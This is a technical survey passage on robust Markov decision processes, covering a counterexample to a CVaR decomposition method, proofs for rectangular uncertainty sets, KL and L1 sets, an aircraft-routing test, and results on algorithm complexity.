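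A budget that lasts for the whole sequence links nature's choices at different steps, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the usual Bellman equation does not apply. For a fixed policy there is a way round this, which Pflug and Pichler had found. After the first transition, the planner computes the CVaR of the remaining return at a new level:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(X) = \min_{\zeta}\ \sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\lambda\zeta_s/\hat p_s}(X \mid s), \qquad \zeta_s \le \frac{\hat p_s}{\lambda}.$$

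Here $\hat p_s$ is the nominal probability of reaching state $s$, and $\zeta_s$ is the probability that nature assigns to it. If nature uses its whole budget to make $s$ more likely, then $\zeta_s = \hat p_s/\lambda$, the new level is 1, and the planner uses the ordinary mean from then on.

Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a method for choosing policies. They added the current risk level to the state and chose the best action for each pair of state and level. Since the level can be any number between 0 and 1, their value iteration computes values at selected levels and interpolates between them. They tested it on path planning in a grid with thousands of states, and claimed that a fine enough set of levels would give the optimal policy.

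Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this claim is false, no matter how fine the set of levels is. In their counterexample, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the planner can take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise, or a safe action that pays 0. In the second state, the only action pays 10.

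With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of a 0.2 chance of −50 and a 0.3 chance of 10, so the CVaR is $(0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = -14$. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but Chow and colleagues' method gives 4.

Let $\zeta$ be the probability that nature assigns to the first state. In the decomposition, the safe action has the value $10 - 10\zeta$, which nature would minimise by setting $\zeta = 1$. But the method lets the planner choose an action after seeing $\zeta$. At $\zeta = 1$ the risk level in the first state is 1, so the planner would switch to the gamble and collect its mean of 40. Nature's best choice is therefore $\zeta = 0.6$, where both actions give 4. A real planner cannot respond to $\zeta$ in this way, because $\zeta$ is only used to compute the CVaR of a policy that is already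 fixed. Since the two actions tie at $\zeta = 0.6$, an algorithm could even select the gamble, whose true value is −14.

The mistake is to swap the order of a maximum and a minimum. The formula and the budget interpretation remain correct for evaluating a fixed policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to policies that depend on the risk level. The value the method computes for such a policy can differ from the policy's actual CVaR, a difference the paper calls the CVaR evaluation gap. The counterexample also affects several later algorithms built on the same decomposition, including some for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

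Value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst fraction of outcomes, does not have this problem. Its decomposition takes a maximum over the risk levels instead of a minimum, and the order of two maxima does not affect the result.

An older method of optimising the CVaR of the total return is still valid. It uses the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(X) = \max_z\left\{z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

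For a fixed target $z$, the planner minimises the expected shortfall below $z$. This problem is an ordinary MDP once the state includes the rewards received so far. The planner then chooses the best $z$. In the counterexample, $z = 0$ gives 0 for the safe action and −20 for the gamble, while $z = 10$ gives 0 and −14, so the method chooses correctly. The drawback is that the enlarged problem can be very large, because the rewards received so far can take many values.

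## Robust dynamic programming, 2001–2005

By 2000 planners could solve the max-min Bellman equation in several ways, but nobody had proved that its solution is the worst-case return of the best policy. Work published between 2001 and 2005 proved this for rectangular sets and showed how to build such sets from data.

### A game with nature

In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) treated the search for the best policy under the worst model as a stochastic dynamic game between the planner and nature. In the game's security equilibrium, each side plays the strategy with the best guaranteed result for itself. They showed that this equilibrium gives the optimal policy and its value under the worst model.

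They also showed that the problem is NP-hard for uncertainty sets in general but tractable for convex ones, meaning sets that contain every mixture of any two of their members. For example, suppose each successor $i$ has a probability of either zero or a fixed number $w_i$. Finding even one distribution in this set requires choosing some of the numbers $w_i$ that add up to exactly 1, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. If each probability may instead take any value from zero to $w_i$, the set is convex, and the sorting procedure for interval bounds quickly finds the worst distribution. In Iyengar's account of their work, convexity applies to the set of distributions for each state and action. When nature's choices in different states depend on each other, convexity alone does not make the problem tractable.

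The game includes ordinary planning and Heger's worst-outcome problem as special cases. Bagnell and colleagues also claimed a connection with H∞ control, which penalizes nature's choices instead of limiting them. The two approaches are related because a limit has the same effect as a penalty with the right weight.

Robust dynamic programming was also applied to nearly Markovian processes, in which the next state depends slightly on earlier history. Suppose the machine's breakdown probability varies between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on how long ago the operator last maintained it. A planner who does not want to track this history can use the whole interval as the uncertainty set. The max-min value is then a lower bound on what the policy earns in the real process.

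Nilim and El Ghaoui write in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the 2001 report gave the max-min recursion without proof and proposed no specific algorithm for convex sets. Their work and Iyengar's, both published as journal articles in 2005, supplied proofs and algorithms.

### Rectangular sets

Iyengar took the rectangularity condition from work by the economists Epstein and Schneider on decisions with uncertain probabilities. In symbols, a rectangular set is the product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

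$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

The set then contains every transition model formed by taking one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. If a machine breaks down with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and its repairs succeed with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the plausible pairs of probabilities fill a rectangle. In Iyengar's version, the choices of distribution are also independent over time.

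To see why planning state by state needs this condition, consider a fixed policy. Let $p$ be the distribution of the next state, $P'$ the model that governs all later steps, and $V^{P'}(s')$ the resulting expected return from state $s'$. Then

$$\min_{p,\,P'} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V^{P'}(s') \;\ge\; \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\min_{P'} V^{P'}(s').$$

On the left, nature chooses $p$ and $P'$ together. On the right, as in the Bellman equation, it chooses the worst later model separately for each next state. The inequality holds because no $V^{P'}(s')$ is below its minimum over $P'$. Rectangularity makes the two sides equal by ensuring that a single later model is the worst for every next state and remains available whatever $p$ is. Without rectangularity, the equation still gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, but the bound may be far too pessimistic.

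Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball, tells the planner at the first step whether it is green, and reveals its colour at the second. The probability of red is 1/3 for any mixture. But a rectangular set lets nature choose a different mixture at each step. If all 60 are green at the first step, the ball is not green with probability 1/3. If all 60 are blue at the second step, a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. A bet on red then seems to win with probability only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

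Whether the assumption is reasonable may depend on how quickly the process returns to the same state. Iyengar considers it suitable for road traffic, where delays can change before a driver returns to the same junction. It is less suitable for data networks, where messages return to the same node before conditions have changed.

### Why the equation gives the worst-case return

Write $(Tv)(s)$ for the right-hand side of the max-min Bellman equation:

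$$(Tv)(s) = \max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s')\right\}.$$

The first step is to show that $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value functions closer together by a fixed factor. Let $u$ and $v$ be two value functions that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For some state and action, let $p_v$ be the plausible distribution that gives $v$ its lowest expected value. Then

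$$\min_p \sum_{s'} p(s')\,u(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} p_v(s')\,u(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} p_v(s')\,v(s') + d \;=\; \min_p \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') + d.$$

The first inequality holds because $p_v$ is one of the distributions nature could choose against $u$, and the second because $u$ exceeds $v$ by at most $d$. Discounting, adding the reward and taking the best action give $(Tu)(s) \le (Tv)(s) + \gamma d$. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the opposite bound, so $Tu$ and $Tv$ differ by at most $\gamma d$.

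If the equation had two solutions at a distance $d$, applying $T$ would leave both unchanged, so $d \le \gamma d$ and $d$ must be zero. The solution $v^*$ is therefore unique, and value iteration converges to it, with an error that shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ in each round. This argument does not use rectangularity, and it does not prove that $v^*$ is the best achievable worst-case return. Iyengar notes that Satia's 1968 doctoral thesis contained the equation but no explicit proof that its solution is optimal in this sense.

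That proof has two halves. For the first, suppose the planner always takes an action that attains the maximum in the equation. Then for every plausible distribution $p$,

$$v^*(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v^*(s').$$

The same inequality holds at every later state, so after $n$ steps, $v^*(s)$ is at most the expected discounted reward so far plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of $v^*$ at the state reached. The last term tends to zero as $n$ grows, so this stationary, deterministic policy earns at least $v^*$, even if nature changes the distribution at every step.

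For the second half, let $p^*_{s,a}$ be the worst distribution for $v^*$ in each state $s$ and action $a$. Because the set is rectangular, these distributions together form a plausible model $P^*$. Under $P^*$, every action satisfies the inequality in the opposite direction:

$$v^*(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p^*_{s,a}(s')\,v^*(s').$$

Applying it repeatedly shows that no policy can earn more than $v^*$ under $P^*$, even if it uses memory or randomisation. (If a set has no worst distribution because it excludes its boundary, nature can still bring the return arbitrarily close to $v^*$.) The best worst-case return is therefore $v^*$, and a stationary deterministic policy achieves it.

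The proof also shows that the value is the same whether nature fixes its model once or changes it at every step, because the planner can guarantee $v^*$ even against a changing model and nature can hold the planner to $v^*$ with the single model $P^*$. The value also doesn't depend on who commits first, a result Nilim and El Ghaoui call perfect duality. They show that it is the same when the two sides move in turn. For discounted problems with a finite number of steps, they found that the difference in value between fixed and changing models shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ with each added step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fifty more steps reduce the difference to about half a per cent of its original size.

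Iyengar proved that fixed and changing models give the same worst-case return when the planner uses a stationary policy, but added that a stationary policy is not optimal against a fixed, unknown model. This second claim is wrong for the worst-case return, because $P^*$ is a fixed model and no policy has an expected return above $v^*$ under it. In the machine example, where $P^*$ has $q = 0.3$, an operator who tries one run before switching to maintenance can expect 48.25 under $P^*$, compared with 50 for maintenance from the start. The claim makes sense for a planner who also cares about the return under other plausible models, where a policy that learns may do much better.

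Of the three standard methods for solving an MDP, value iteration and policy iteration carry over to the robust problem, but linear programming does not. When the model is known, the optimal values are the smallest numbers that satisfy

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every state and action, and these constraints are linear. In the robust problem, a value function satisfies the constraint if the inequality holds for at least one plausible distribution. The permitted value functions then form a union of many regions, which is generally not convex.

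### The inner problem for KL sets

The general theory leaves open how to solve the inner problem, which every round of value iteration poses once for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui proposed sets based on KL divergence, and Iyengar arrived at the same solution independently. One of these sets contains every distribution within a given divergence $\tau$ of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \{\,p : \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) \le \tau\,\}.$$

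The variational formula for exponential utility reduces this inner problem to a search over one number. For any $p$ in the set and any $\beta > 0$, the quantity $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) - \tau$ is zero or negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_p[v] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p[v] + \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) - \tau\big) \;\ge\; \rho_\beta(v) - \frac{\tau}{\beta}.$$

The second inequality holds because $\rho_\beta(v)$ is the minimum of the expected value plus the KL penalty. Every $\beta$ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the highest of these bounds is exact:

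$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\tau} \mathbb{E}_p[v] \;=\; \max_{\beta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-\beta v(s')} - \frac{\tau}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The bound is exact. Nature's best response to a penalty is to multiply each nominal probability by $e^{-\beta v(s')}$ and rescale. If $\beta$ gives the resulting distribution a divergence of exactly $\tau$, that distribution lies in the set and both inequalities become equalities. If $\tau$ is large enough for nature to put all the probability on the worst successor, the bound approaches the worst value as $\beta \to \infty$.

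For the machine with a nominal $q$ of 0.2, future values of 50 and 25, and $\tau = 0.0282$, the bound is 41.7 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 41.9 at $\beta = 0.04$. It is highest at $\beta = 0.0216$, where $\rho_\beta$ is 43.8 and $\tau/\beta$ is 1.3, so the worst expected future value is 42.5. This corresponds to a breakdown probability of 0.3, the same as with the interval from 0.1 to 0.3.

Limiting the divergence has the same effect here as penalizing it, but the penalty that matches a given limit depends on the future values. If those values were 50 and 40, a planner with $\beta$ fixed at 0.0216 would use a breakdown probability of only 0.237. With the divergence limited to 0.0282, nature would still raise the probability to 0.3, because distortions within the limit carry no penalty.

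Bisection finds the best $\beta$ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The search is easier in terms of the penalty weight $1/\beta$, which lies between zero and the spread of the future values divided by $\tau$, here $25/0.0282 = 887$. A weight of 443 gives $q = 0.209$, whose divergence is well below the limit, so the weight is too high. After further halvings, a weight of 55 gives $q = 0.282$, still within the limit, while 28 gives $q = 0.381$, outside it. The search continues between 28 and 55 and converges to 46.4.

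Each trial takes one pass through the successors, and each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes three or four more trials. Reaching an accuracy of $\delta$ with $|S|$ successors takes on the order of $|S|\log(v_{\max}/\delta)$ operations, where $v_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the values, compared with on the order of $|S|$ for an ordinary average. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore say that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost".

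### L1 sets and a quadratic approximation

Iyengar also analysed sets that limit the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\sum_{s'} |p(s') - \hat p(s')| \le d.$$

Moving an amount $x$ of probability from one successor to another changes the sum by up to $2x$, so nature can move at least $d/2$. It adds this amount to the successor with the lowest value and takes it from the others, starting with the highest-valued. Suppose successors worth 10, 5 and 0 have nominal probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With $d = 1$, nature moves 0.5 to the worst successor, taking 0.4 from the best and 0.1 from the middle one. The probabilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected value falls from 5.5 to 1. Unlike bisection, this method gives an exact answer. Sorting the successors takes on the order of $|S|\log|S|$ operations, and the rest takes a single pass.

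An L1 set can enclose a KL set. Half the square of the L1 distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so every distribution within a divergence of $\tau$ is also within an L1 distance of $\sqrt{2\tau}$. For $\tau = 0.0282$ this distance is 0.237, which lets the breakdown probability rise to 0.319 and lowers the worst expected future value from 42.5 to 42.0. Iyengar gives the distance as $\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,\tau}$, which is correct only for divergences in base-2 logarithms. The KL calculation uses natural logarithms, and for its $\tau$ Iyengar's formula gives 0.198. This is too small to include $q = 0.3$, which is at an L1 distance of 0.2 from the nominal distribution.

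A third family replaces the KL divergence with $\sum (p-\hat p)^2/\hat p$. As long as no probability reaches zero, the worst expected value is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt{\tau}$ times the nominal standard deviation. For the machine this is $45 - 0.168 \times 10 = 43.3$, which corresponds to $q = 0.267$. This set lies inside the KL set with the same limit, so it may exclude a true model that the KL set contains.

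Iyengar used the quadratic sets to compare the running times of ordinary and robust value iteration on randomly generated problems with ten actions per state and a discount factor of 0.9. With 500 states, both methods took a little over 150 rounds, but the ordinary version ran in about 4.7 seconds and the robust version in between 8 and 9. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds. The ratio of robust to ordinary running time grew from 1.4 at 400 states to 4.8 at 2,000, much faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Iyengar cautioned that neither program was optimised and that the results were preliminary.

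### Sizing the set from data

The main advantage of KL sets is that statistical theory says how large to make them. Let the nominal distribution be the observed frequencies after $n$ trials of an action in a state. For large $n$, the quantity $2n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$, with $p$ the true distribution, approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard distribution in statistics. Its degrees of freedom are the number of possible successors minus one. To include the true distribution with probability 95%, the planner therefore sets

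$$\tau = \frac{\chi^2_{0.95}}{2n},$$

where $\chi^2_{0.95}$ is the value that the chi-square variable stays below with probability 0.95.

The machine has two possible successors after a run, so $\chi^2_{0.95} = 3.84$. After 100 runs with 20 breakdowns, $\tau$ is 0.0192 and the set contains every $q$ from 0.126 to 0.282. This range is narrower than Hoeffding's inequality gives, but it relies on a large sample. The limit of 0.0282 used above corresponds to about 68 runs. After 10,000 runs with 2,000 breakdowns, the upper end is 0.208, so running is again the better choice.

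The set must be larger when there are more possible successors. With 100 successors, $\chi^2_{0.95}$ is about 123, and after 100 trials $\tau$ is 0.62, about 32 times its value for the machine. A planner who can rule out most successors in advance needs much less data to reach the same $\tau$.

If the true model is in the set, the policy's true expected return is at least the max-min value. This guarantee covers only the expected return, not the return on any single run. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The probability can be higher because the guarantee may hold even when the true model lies outside the set. After the 10,000 runs, the guaranteed expected return is 52.7. The guarantee still holds if $q$ is below the lower limit and fails only if $q$ is above the upper limit, which has about a 2.5% chance.

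In a larger problem, the set for each state and action needs a confidence level above 95%, as with intervals. With 100 separate 95% sets and independent errors, the probability that every set contains its true transition distribution is only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also propose a region based on the likelihood of the whole transition matrix, containing every matrix under which the observed data are not too improbable. This region is not rectangular, because the likelihood limit applies to all the rows together, so the worse one row fits the data, the better the others must fit. To obtain separate inner problems, they let each row fit as badly as it could if all the others fitted perfectly. The resulting rectangular set contains the original region, so it keeps the confidence level, but it also contains matrices that fit badly in every row.

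For a single row, the likelihood region limits $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$, with the two distributions in the opposite order. The order matters for events that have never occurred. After 38 runs without a breakdown, a limit on $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ keeps $q$ at zero, just as the KL penalty does. The 95% likelihood region allows $q$ up to 0.049, and an L1 set also allows $q$ above zero. But the 0.049 comes from a chi-square approximation that is poor in such cases. Even with $q = 0.076$, 38 runs without a breakdown would occur one time in twenty.

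### Tests on stopping and aircraft routing

Iyengar tested KL sets on a problem in which the planner decides at each of ten steps whether to stop and collect a reward or pay a cost and continue. He estimated the nominal model and a separate set for each state from a million observed transitions of a random process with 100 states. At the 95% confidence level, the robust policy's value under the nominal model was about 15% below the optimum. Under the worst model, its value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies chose different actions in only a few states. Iyengar's figures don't compare the policies under the process that generated the data, so the test does not show which would have earned more in practice.

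The aircraft test was motivated by unreliable storm forecasts. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong report in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* that weather caused about 80% of air traffic delay in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001. Controllers usually closed any area with a predicted storm, but 75% of the storm forecasts were false alarms, and the forecasts detected only 28% of actual storms.

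In the simulation, an aircraft flies at 480 nautical miles per hour to a destination 360 miles away. A possible storm lies across the direct route, between 160 and 168 miles from the start, and extends 192 miles to either side. The pilot receives an update every 15 minutes, or every 120 miles, and knows the weather for the next 15 minutes exactly. At each update the aircraft heads for a new point on a grid with 8-mile spacing. Flying straight ahead is best if the storm clears, but if the storm is still there after the first leg, the aircraft needs a long detour. A route slightly to one side shortens that detour but adds some distance in good weather.

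The storm follows a two-state Markov process. In the past data, a storm persisted in 80 of 100 stormy periods, and a new one appeared in 25 of 100 clear periods. The researchers compared three strategies: avoiding the area completely, minimising the expected delay under these frequencies, and minimising the worst expected delay over a likelihood region around these frequencies.

Avoiding the area made the flight 51.5% longer than the direct route. If the estimated probabilities were exactly right, the ordinary MDP policy reduced the delay to 8.02%. With uncertain probabilities, its delay was at least 25.1%, and the robust policy's delay was almost 10% lower. Nilim and colleagues do not say whether this means percentage points or a tenth of the delay, although they give another difference between strategies in percentage points. The ordinary algorithm took 3.83 seconds and the robust one took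 8.32 seconds.

Most of the improvement over current practice thus came from planning with updates instead of closing the area. The robust method added a smaller gain when the probabilities were wrong. The test covered one aircraft and one storm that did not move. With $m$ storms the weather has $2^m$ possible states, and Nilim and colleagues considered about ten storms manageable.

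## How long the algorithms take, 1993–2026

Finding the worst plausible distribution for one state and action takes little time for intervals, L1 sets and KL sets. The time to solve the whole problem also depends on how many times the planner has to do this.

Each round of value iteration multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so cutting the initial error a thousandfold takes up to 66 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Each round requires solving one inner problem for every state-action pair. With 500 states and ten actions, that is up to 330,000 inner problems at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 3.4 million at $\gamma = 0.99$.

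These numbers matter most to a planner who solves each inner problem with a general linear-programming routine. In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) report that the worst-case running time of such routines grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states. Doubling the number of states then multiplies the time for each inner problem by about 16, whereas with sorting the time only slightly more than doubles.

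Robust policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds, because an exact evaluation accounts for the whole future at once. For the machine with $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3, it evaluates two policies, "always run" and "always maintain", whether $\gamma$ is 0.9 or 0.99. However, evaluating a policy in each round requires solving nature's MDP instead of a system of linear equations. Ho and colleagues consider the method practical only for small problems.

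### Planning as a two-player game

In a turn-based stochastic game, one player moves in some states and tries to raise the return, while an opponent moves in the others and tries to lower it. A robust MDP becomes such a game if a state is added after each choice of action, where nature picks a distribution. Nature need only choose among the corners of the uncertainty set. After "run", for example, its moves are $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$.

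Zhong and Ye (2026) give the reverse translation in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They turn each of the opponent's states into a state with a single action, whose uncertainty set contains every mixture of the opponent's moves.

The correspondence suggests that results about games should carry over to robust planning. In 2013 Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that strategy iteration, the game version of policy iteration, is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. In 2021 Behzadian, Petrik and Ho claimed without proof that a polynomial bound for certain robust MDPs follows from this theorem.

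In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) call that claim an oversight, partly because the game can be far larger than the robust MDP. Suppose an action has 20 equally likely successors and each probability may be off by up to 0.01. At every corner of the set of allowed distributions, ten probabilities are at their upper limits and ten at their lower limits, so nature has 184,756 moves, or about 138 billion if there are 40 successors.

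### Shortcuts that can loop

One shortcut is to fix nature's latest choice while evaluating a policy, which reduces the evaluation to solving linear equations. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed this for games in 1969, but Van der Wal showed in 1978 that the algorithm can loop forever. Condon found in 1993 that several other variants have the same defect.

A variant of the machine example shows how this happens. Suppose that running never breaks the machine but may force the owner to sell it for 60 at the next step, with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Running still earns 10, maintenance earns 5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value $v$ of owning the machine satisfies

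$$v = \max\{\,10 + 0.9\min(v, 60),\;\; 5 + 0.9\,v\,\}.$$

The solution is 64: the owner runs the machine and nature forces a sale.

If the shortcut starts at 50, the value of constant maintenance, nature does not force a sale, because 50 is less than 60. Running then looks better, at 55. Fixing both choices, running and no forced sale, gives a value of 100. At that value nature would force a sale, which makes running worth 64, so maintenance looks better, at 95. But constant maintenance is worth 50, so the calculation returns to its starting value.

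The early robust algorithms may have a similar weakness. According to Ho and colleagues, Kaufman and Schaefer's *Robust Modified Policy Iteration* (2013) casts doubt on the convergence guarantees of both Satia and Lave's method and White and Eldeib's. The general difficulty, Ho and colleagues explain, is that the planner maximises when improving the policy and nature minimises when evaluating it, so errors from an approximate evaluation can lead to an endless cycle.

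Kaufman and Schaefer also evaluate each policy approximately, with a limited number of value updates, but nature re-solves its inner problem in each update. In the example, the value for "run" goes from 50 to 55, 59.5, 63.55 and 64, because nature switches to a forced sale once the value exceeds 60. They prove that the method converges. Value iteration and robust policy iteration are special cases, and one version needs only approximate solutions to the inner problem.

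Their stopping rules use the span, which is the largest change in any state's value during a round minus the smallest. The span is zero when all values rise by the same amount, as in the third round of value iteration for the original machine.

Ho and colleagues' partial policy iteration treats policy evaluation as an MDP in which nature chooses the actions. The planner can solve this MDP approximately by policy iteration or any other fast method. The required accuracy changes during the run, whereas Kaufman and Schaefer's method keeps it fixed. The error still shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ per round. The method also works for s-rectangular sets, in which nature's choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state.

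Ho and colleagues also developed a fast solution to the inner problem for weighted L1 sets, where changing some probabilities uses more of nature's budget than changing others. Sorting successors by value is no longer enough. Take successors worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, weights 1, 1 and 4, and a budget of 1. Moving probability directly from the best successor to the worst uses 5 units of budget per unit moved, so nature could move 0.2 and lower the expected value from 5.5 to 3.5. It does better by first moving 0.4 from the best successor to the middle one, which uses 0.8 of the budget, and then using the rest to redirect 0.067 of that to the worst successor, which lowers the expected value to 3.17.

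The algorithm of Ho and colleagues starts with a budget of zero and follows nature's best response as the budget grows. The time for a full round grows only slightly faster than the time for an ordinary round. They report that their methods together were "many orders of magnitude" faster than value iteration with a linear-programming solver. Some of that gain comes from replacing the solver, but partial policy iteration was itself several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration.

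Filar and Tolwinski had tried in 1991 to repair the original shortcut. They treated it as Newton's method for finding where the residual, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, is zero. If a full step does not reduce the residual enough, their algorithm takes a shorter one. In the sale example, a full step from a value of 50 leads to 100, and the residual changes from 5 to −5 without getting smaller in size. Half a step leads to 75, where the residual is −2.5. The table shows the first four rounds of each method starting from 50, with failed steps halved.

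| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature's choice fixed | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 75 | 62.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Value iteration | 55 | 59.5 | 63.55 | 64 |
| Robust policy iteration | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

(Value iteration is unusually quick here because a sale ends the process.)

The repair works in this example but not in general. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) shows that Filar and Tolwinski's algorithm can loop forever, even in small games, and can stop at an arbitrarily bad policy. This contradicts the original convergence proof. Pérolat and colleagues had already suspected a gap in that proof in 2016.

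Badger and colleagues propose a replacement, residual conditioned policy iteration, which adds an adaptive correction step and always converges. Its worst-case complexity is the same as value iteration's, but in their tests it was several orders of magnitude faster than the other convergent algorithms.

### Strongly polynomial bounds

In 2011 Ye proved that, for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, policy iteration finds the exact solution, rather than an approximation, in strongly polynomial time. The main argument also works for robust MDPs, and Zhong and Ye give it in full.

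The gap of an action is the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, under the worst plausible model. Running the original machine has a gap of $50 - 48.25 = 1.75$. A policy's loss is its largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state. This loss is at least the largest gap among the policy's actions and at most that gap divided by $1-\gamma$. Always running the machine has a loss of 13.8, which lies between the bounds of 1.75 and 17.5.

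Each round of policy iteration multiplies the loss by at most $\gamma$. Let $T$ be the smallest whole number for which $\gamma^T < (1-\gamma)/2$. $T$ is 29 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 528 at $\gamma = 0.99$. After $T$ rounds, the loss is less than half of the largest gap in the earlier policy, so the algorithm never uses the action with that gap again. With $S$ states and $A$ state–action pairs, the algorithm can discard at most $A - S$ actions, since every state has at least one optimal action. It therefore stops after at most $(A-S)\,T$ rounds, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

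This argument bounds the number of policies the planner tries, but not the work of evaluating them. Nature may have exponentially many corners to choose from, so counting discarded corners gives a bound too large to be useful. Asadi and colleagues solved this problem for L∞ sets, in which each probability can differ from its nominal value by at most a fixed amount.

Their proof examines the amounts of probability that must still move between successors to turn nature's current distribution into its best one. The most important of these amounts must at least halve within a limited number of rounds, because otherwise the error could not shrink as fast as it does. But it cannot halve indefinitely, since every such amount is a sum or difference of a few input numbers. For example, sums and differences of 1 and 1,000 include 1, 999, 1,000 and 1,001, which occupy only two of the ranges 1–2, 2–4,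 4–8 and so on. In general, the sums and differences of $n$ numbers reach on the order of $n \log n$ such ranges, however many digits the numbers have.

At a fixed discount factor, nature's policy iteration therefore takes at most on the order of $n^4 \log n$ rounds for $n$ states. Shortly after Asadi and colleagues proved their counting theorem, Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently obtained a stronger version. The bound follows from Asadi and colleagues' version alone.

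A second 2026 paper by Asadi and other researchers covered L1 sets, and Zhong and Ye then improved both bounds. For L1 and interval sets, nature's worst distribution depends only on the order of the successors' values, so its remaining errors come from pairs of states in the wrong order. The differences between $S$ values fall into at most $2S-3$ ranges of doubling size. This leads to a total of on the order of

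$$(A-S+1)\,(S^4 + AS)$$

arithmetic operations at a fixed discount factor. The earlier bound grows roughly as $S^6\log^2 S$ instead of $S^4$, so for 100 states the improvement is more than ten-thousandfold, ignoring constants. These are worst-case limits, not predictions of running time.

Zhong and Ye also cover weighted L1 sets and Wasserstein sets, which limit the total probability moved between states, weighting some moves more heavily than others. For these sets, $S^7$ replaces $S^4$ and the second term gains a factor of $\log S$.

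### Sets defined by any linear inequalities

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, show how to evaluate a fixed policy with a single linear programme when linear inequalities define the uncertainty set, as in White and Eldeib's work. The worst-case values are the largest numbers that satisfy

$$v(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s')$$

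for the policy's action $a$ in every state $s$ and for every plausible distribution $p$. That is an infinite list of conditions, but linear-programming duality replaces it with a short one. The 184,756 corners in the earlier example then need no separate treatment.

Robust policy iteration with this evaluation step takes polynomial time at a fixed discount factor, but it is not known to take strongly polynomial time, because nobody knows a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Zhong and Ye show that this obstacle is hard to avoid. They turn any linear programme that minimises $c \cdot x$ over a bounded region into a robust MDP with one state, one action and $\gamma = \tfrac12$, in which nature chooses $x$ from the region and the reward is $c \cdot x/2$. The same reward arrives at every step, so the total return is $c \cdot x$ and the worst-case value is its minimum over the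 region.

A strongly polynomial method for all such robust MDPs would therefore give one for linear programming, which would solve an open problem on Smale's 1998 list. The proof relies on an uncertain reward, so it does not directly apply when the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

Zhong and Ye also found a linear programme that gives the exact optimal value and all optimal stationary policies. The direct translation fails, as Iyengar had noted, so they write out a run of robust policy iteration as constraints, with one block for each round. The objective gives earlier blocks much larger weights, so that earlier rounds take priority over later ones. At a fixed discount factor, the programme's size is polynomial. But for the machine at $\gamma = 0.9$ it has 88 blocks, while robust policy iteration needs only two evaluations.

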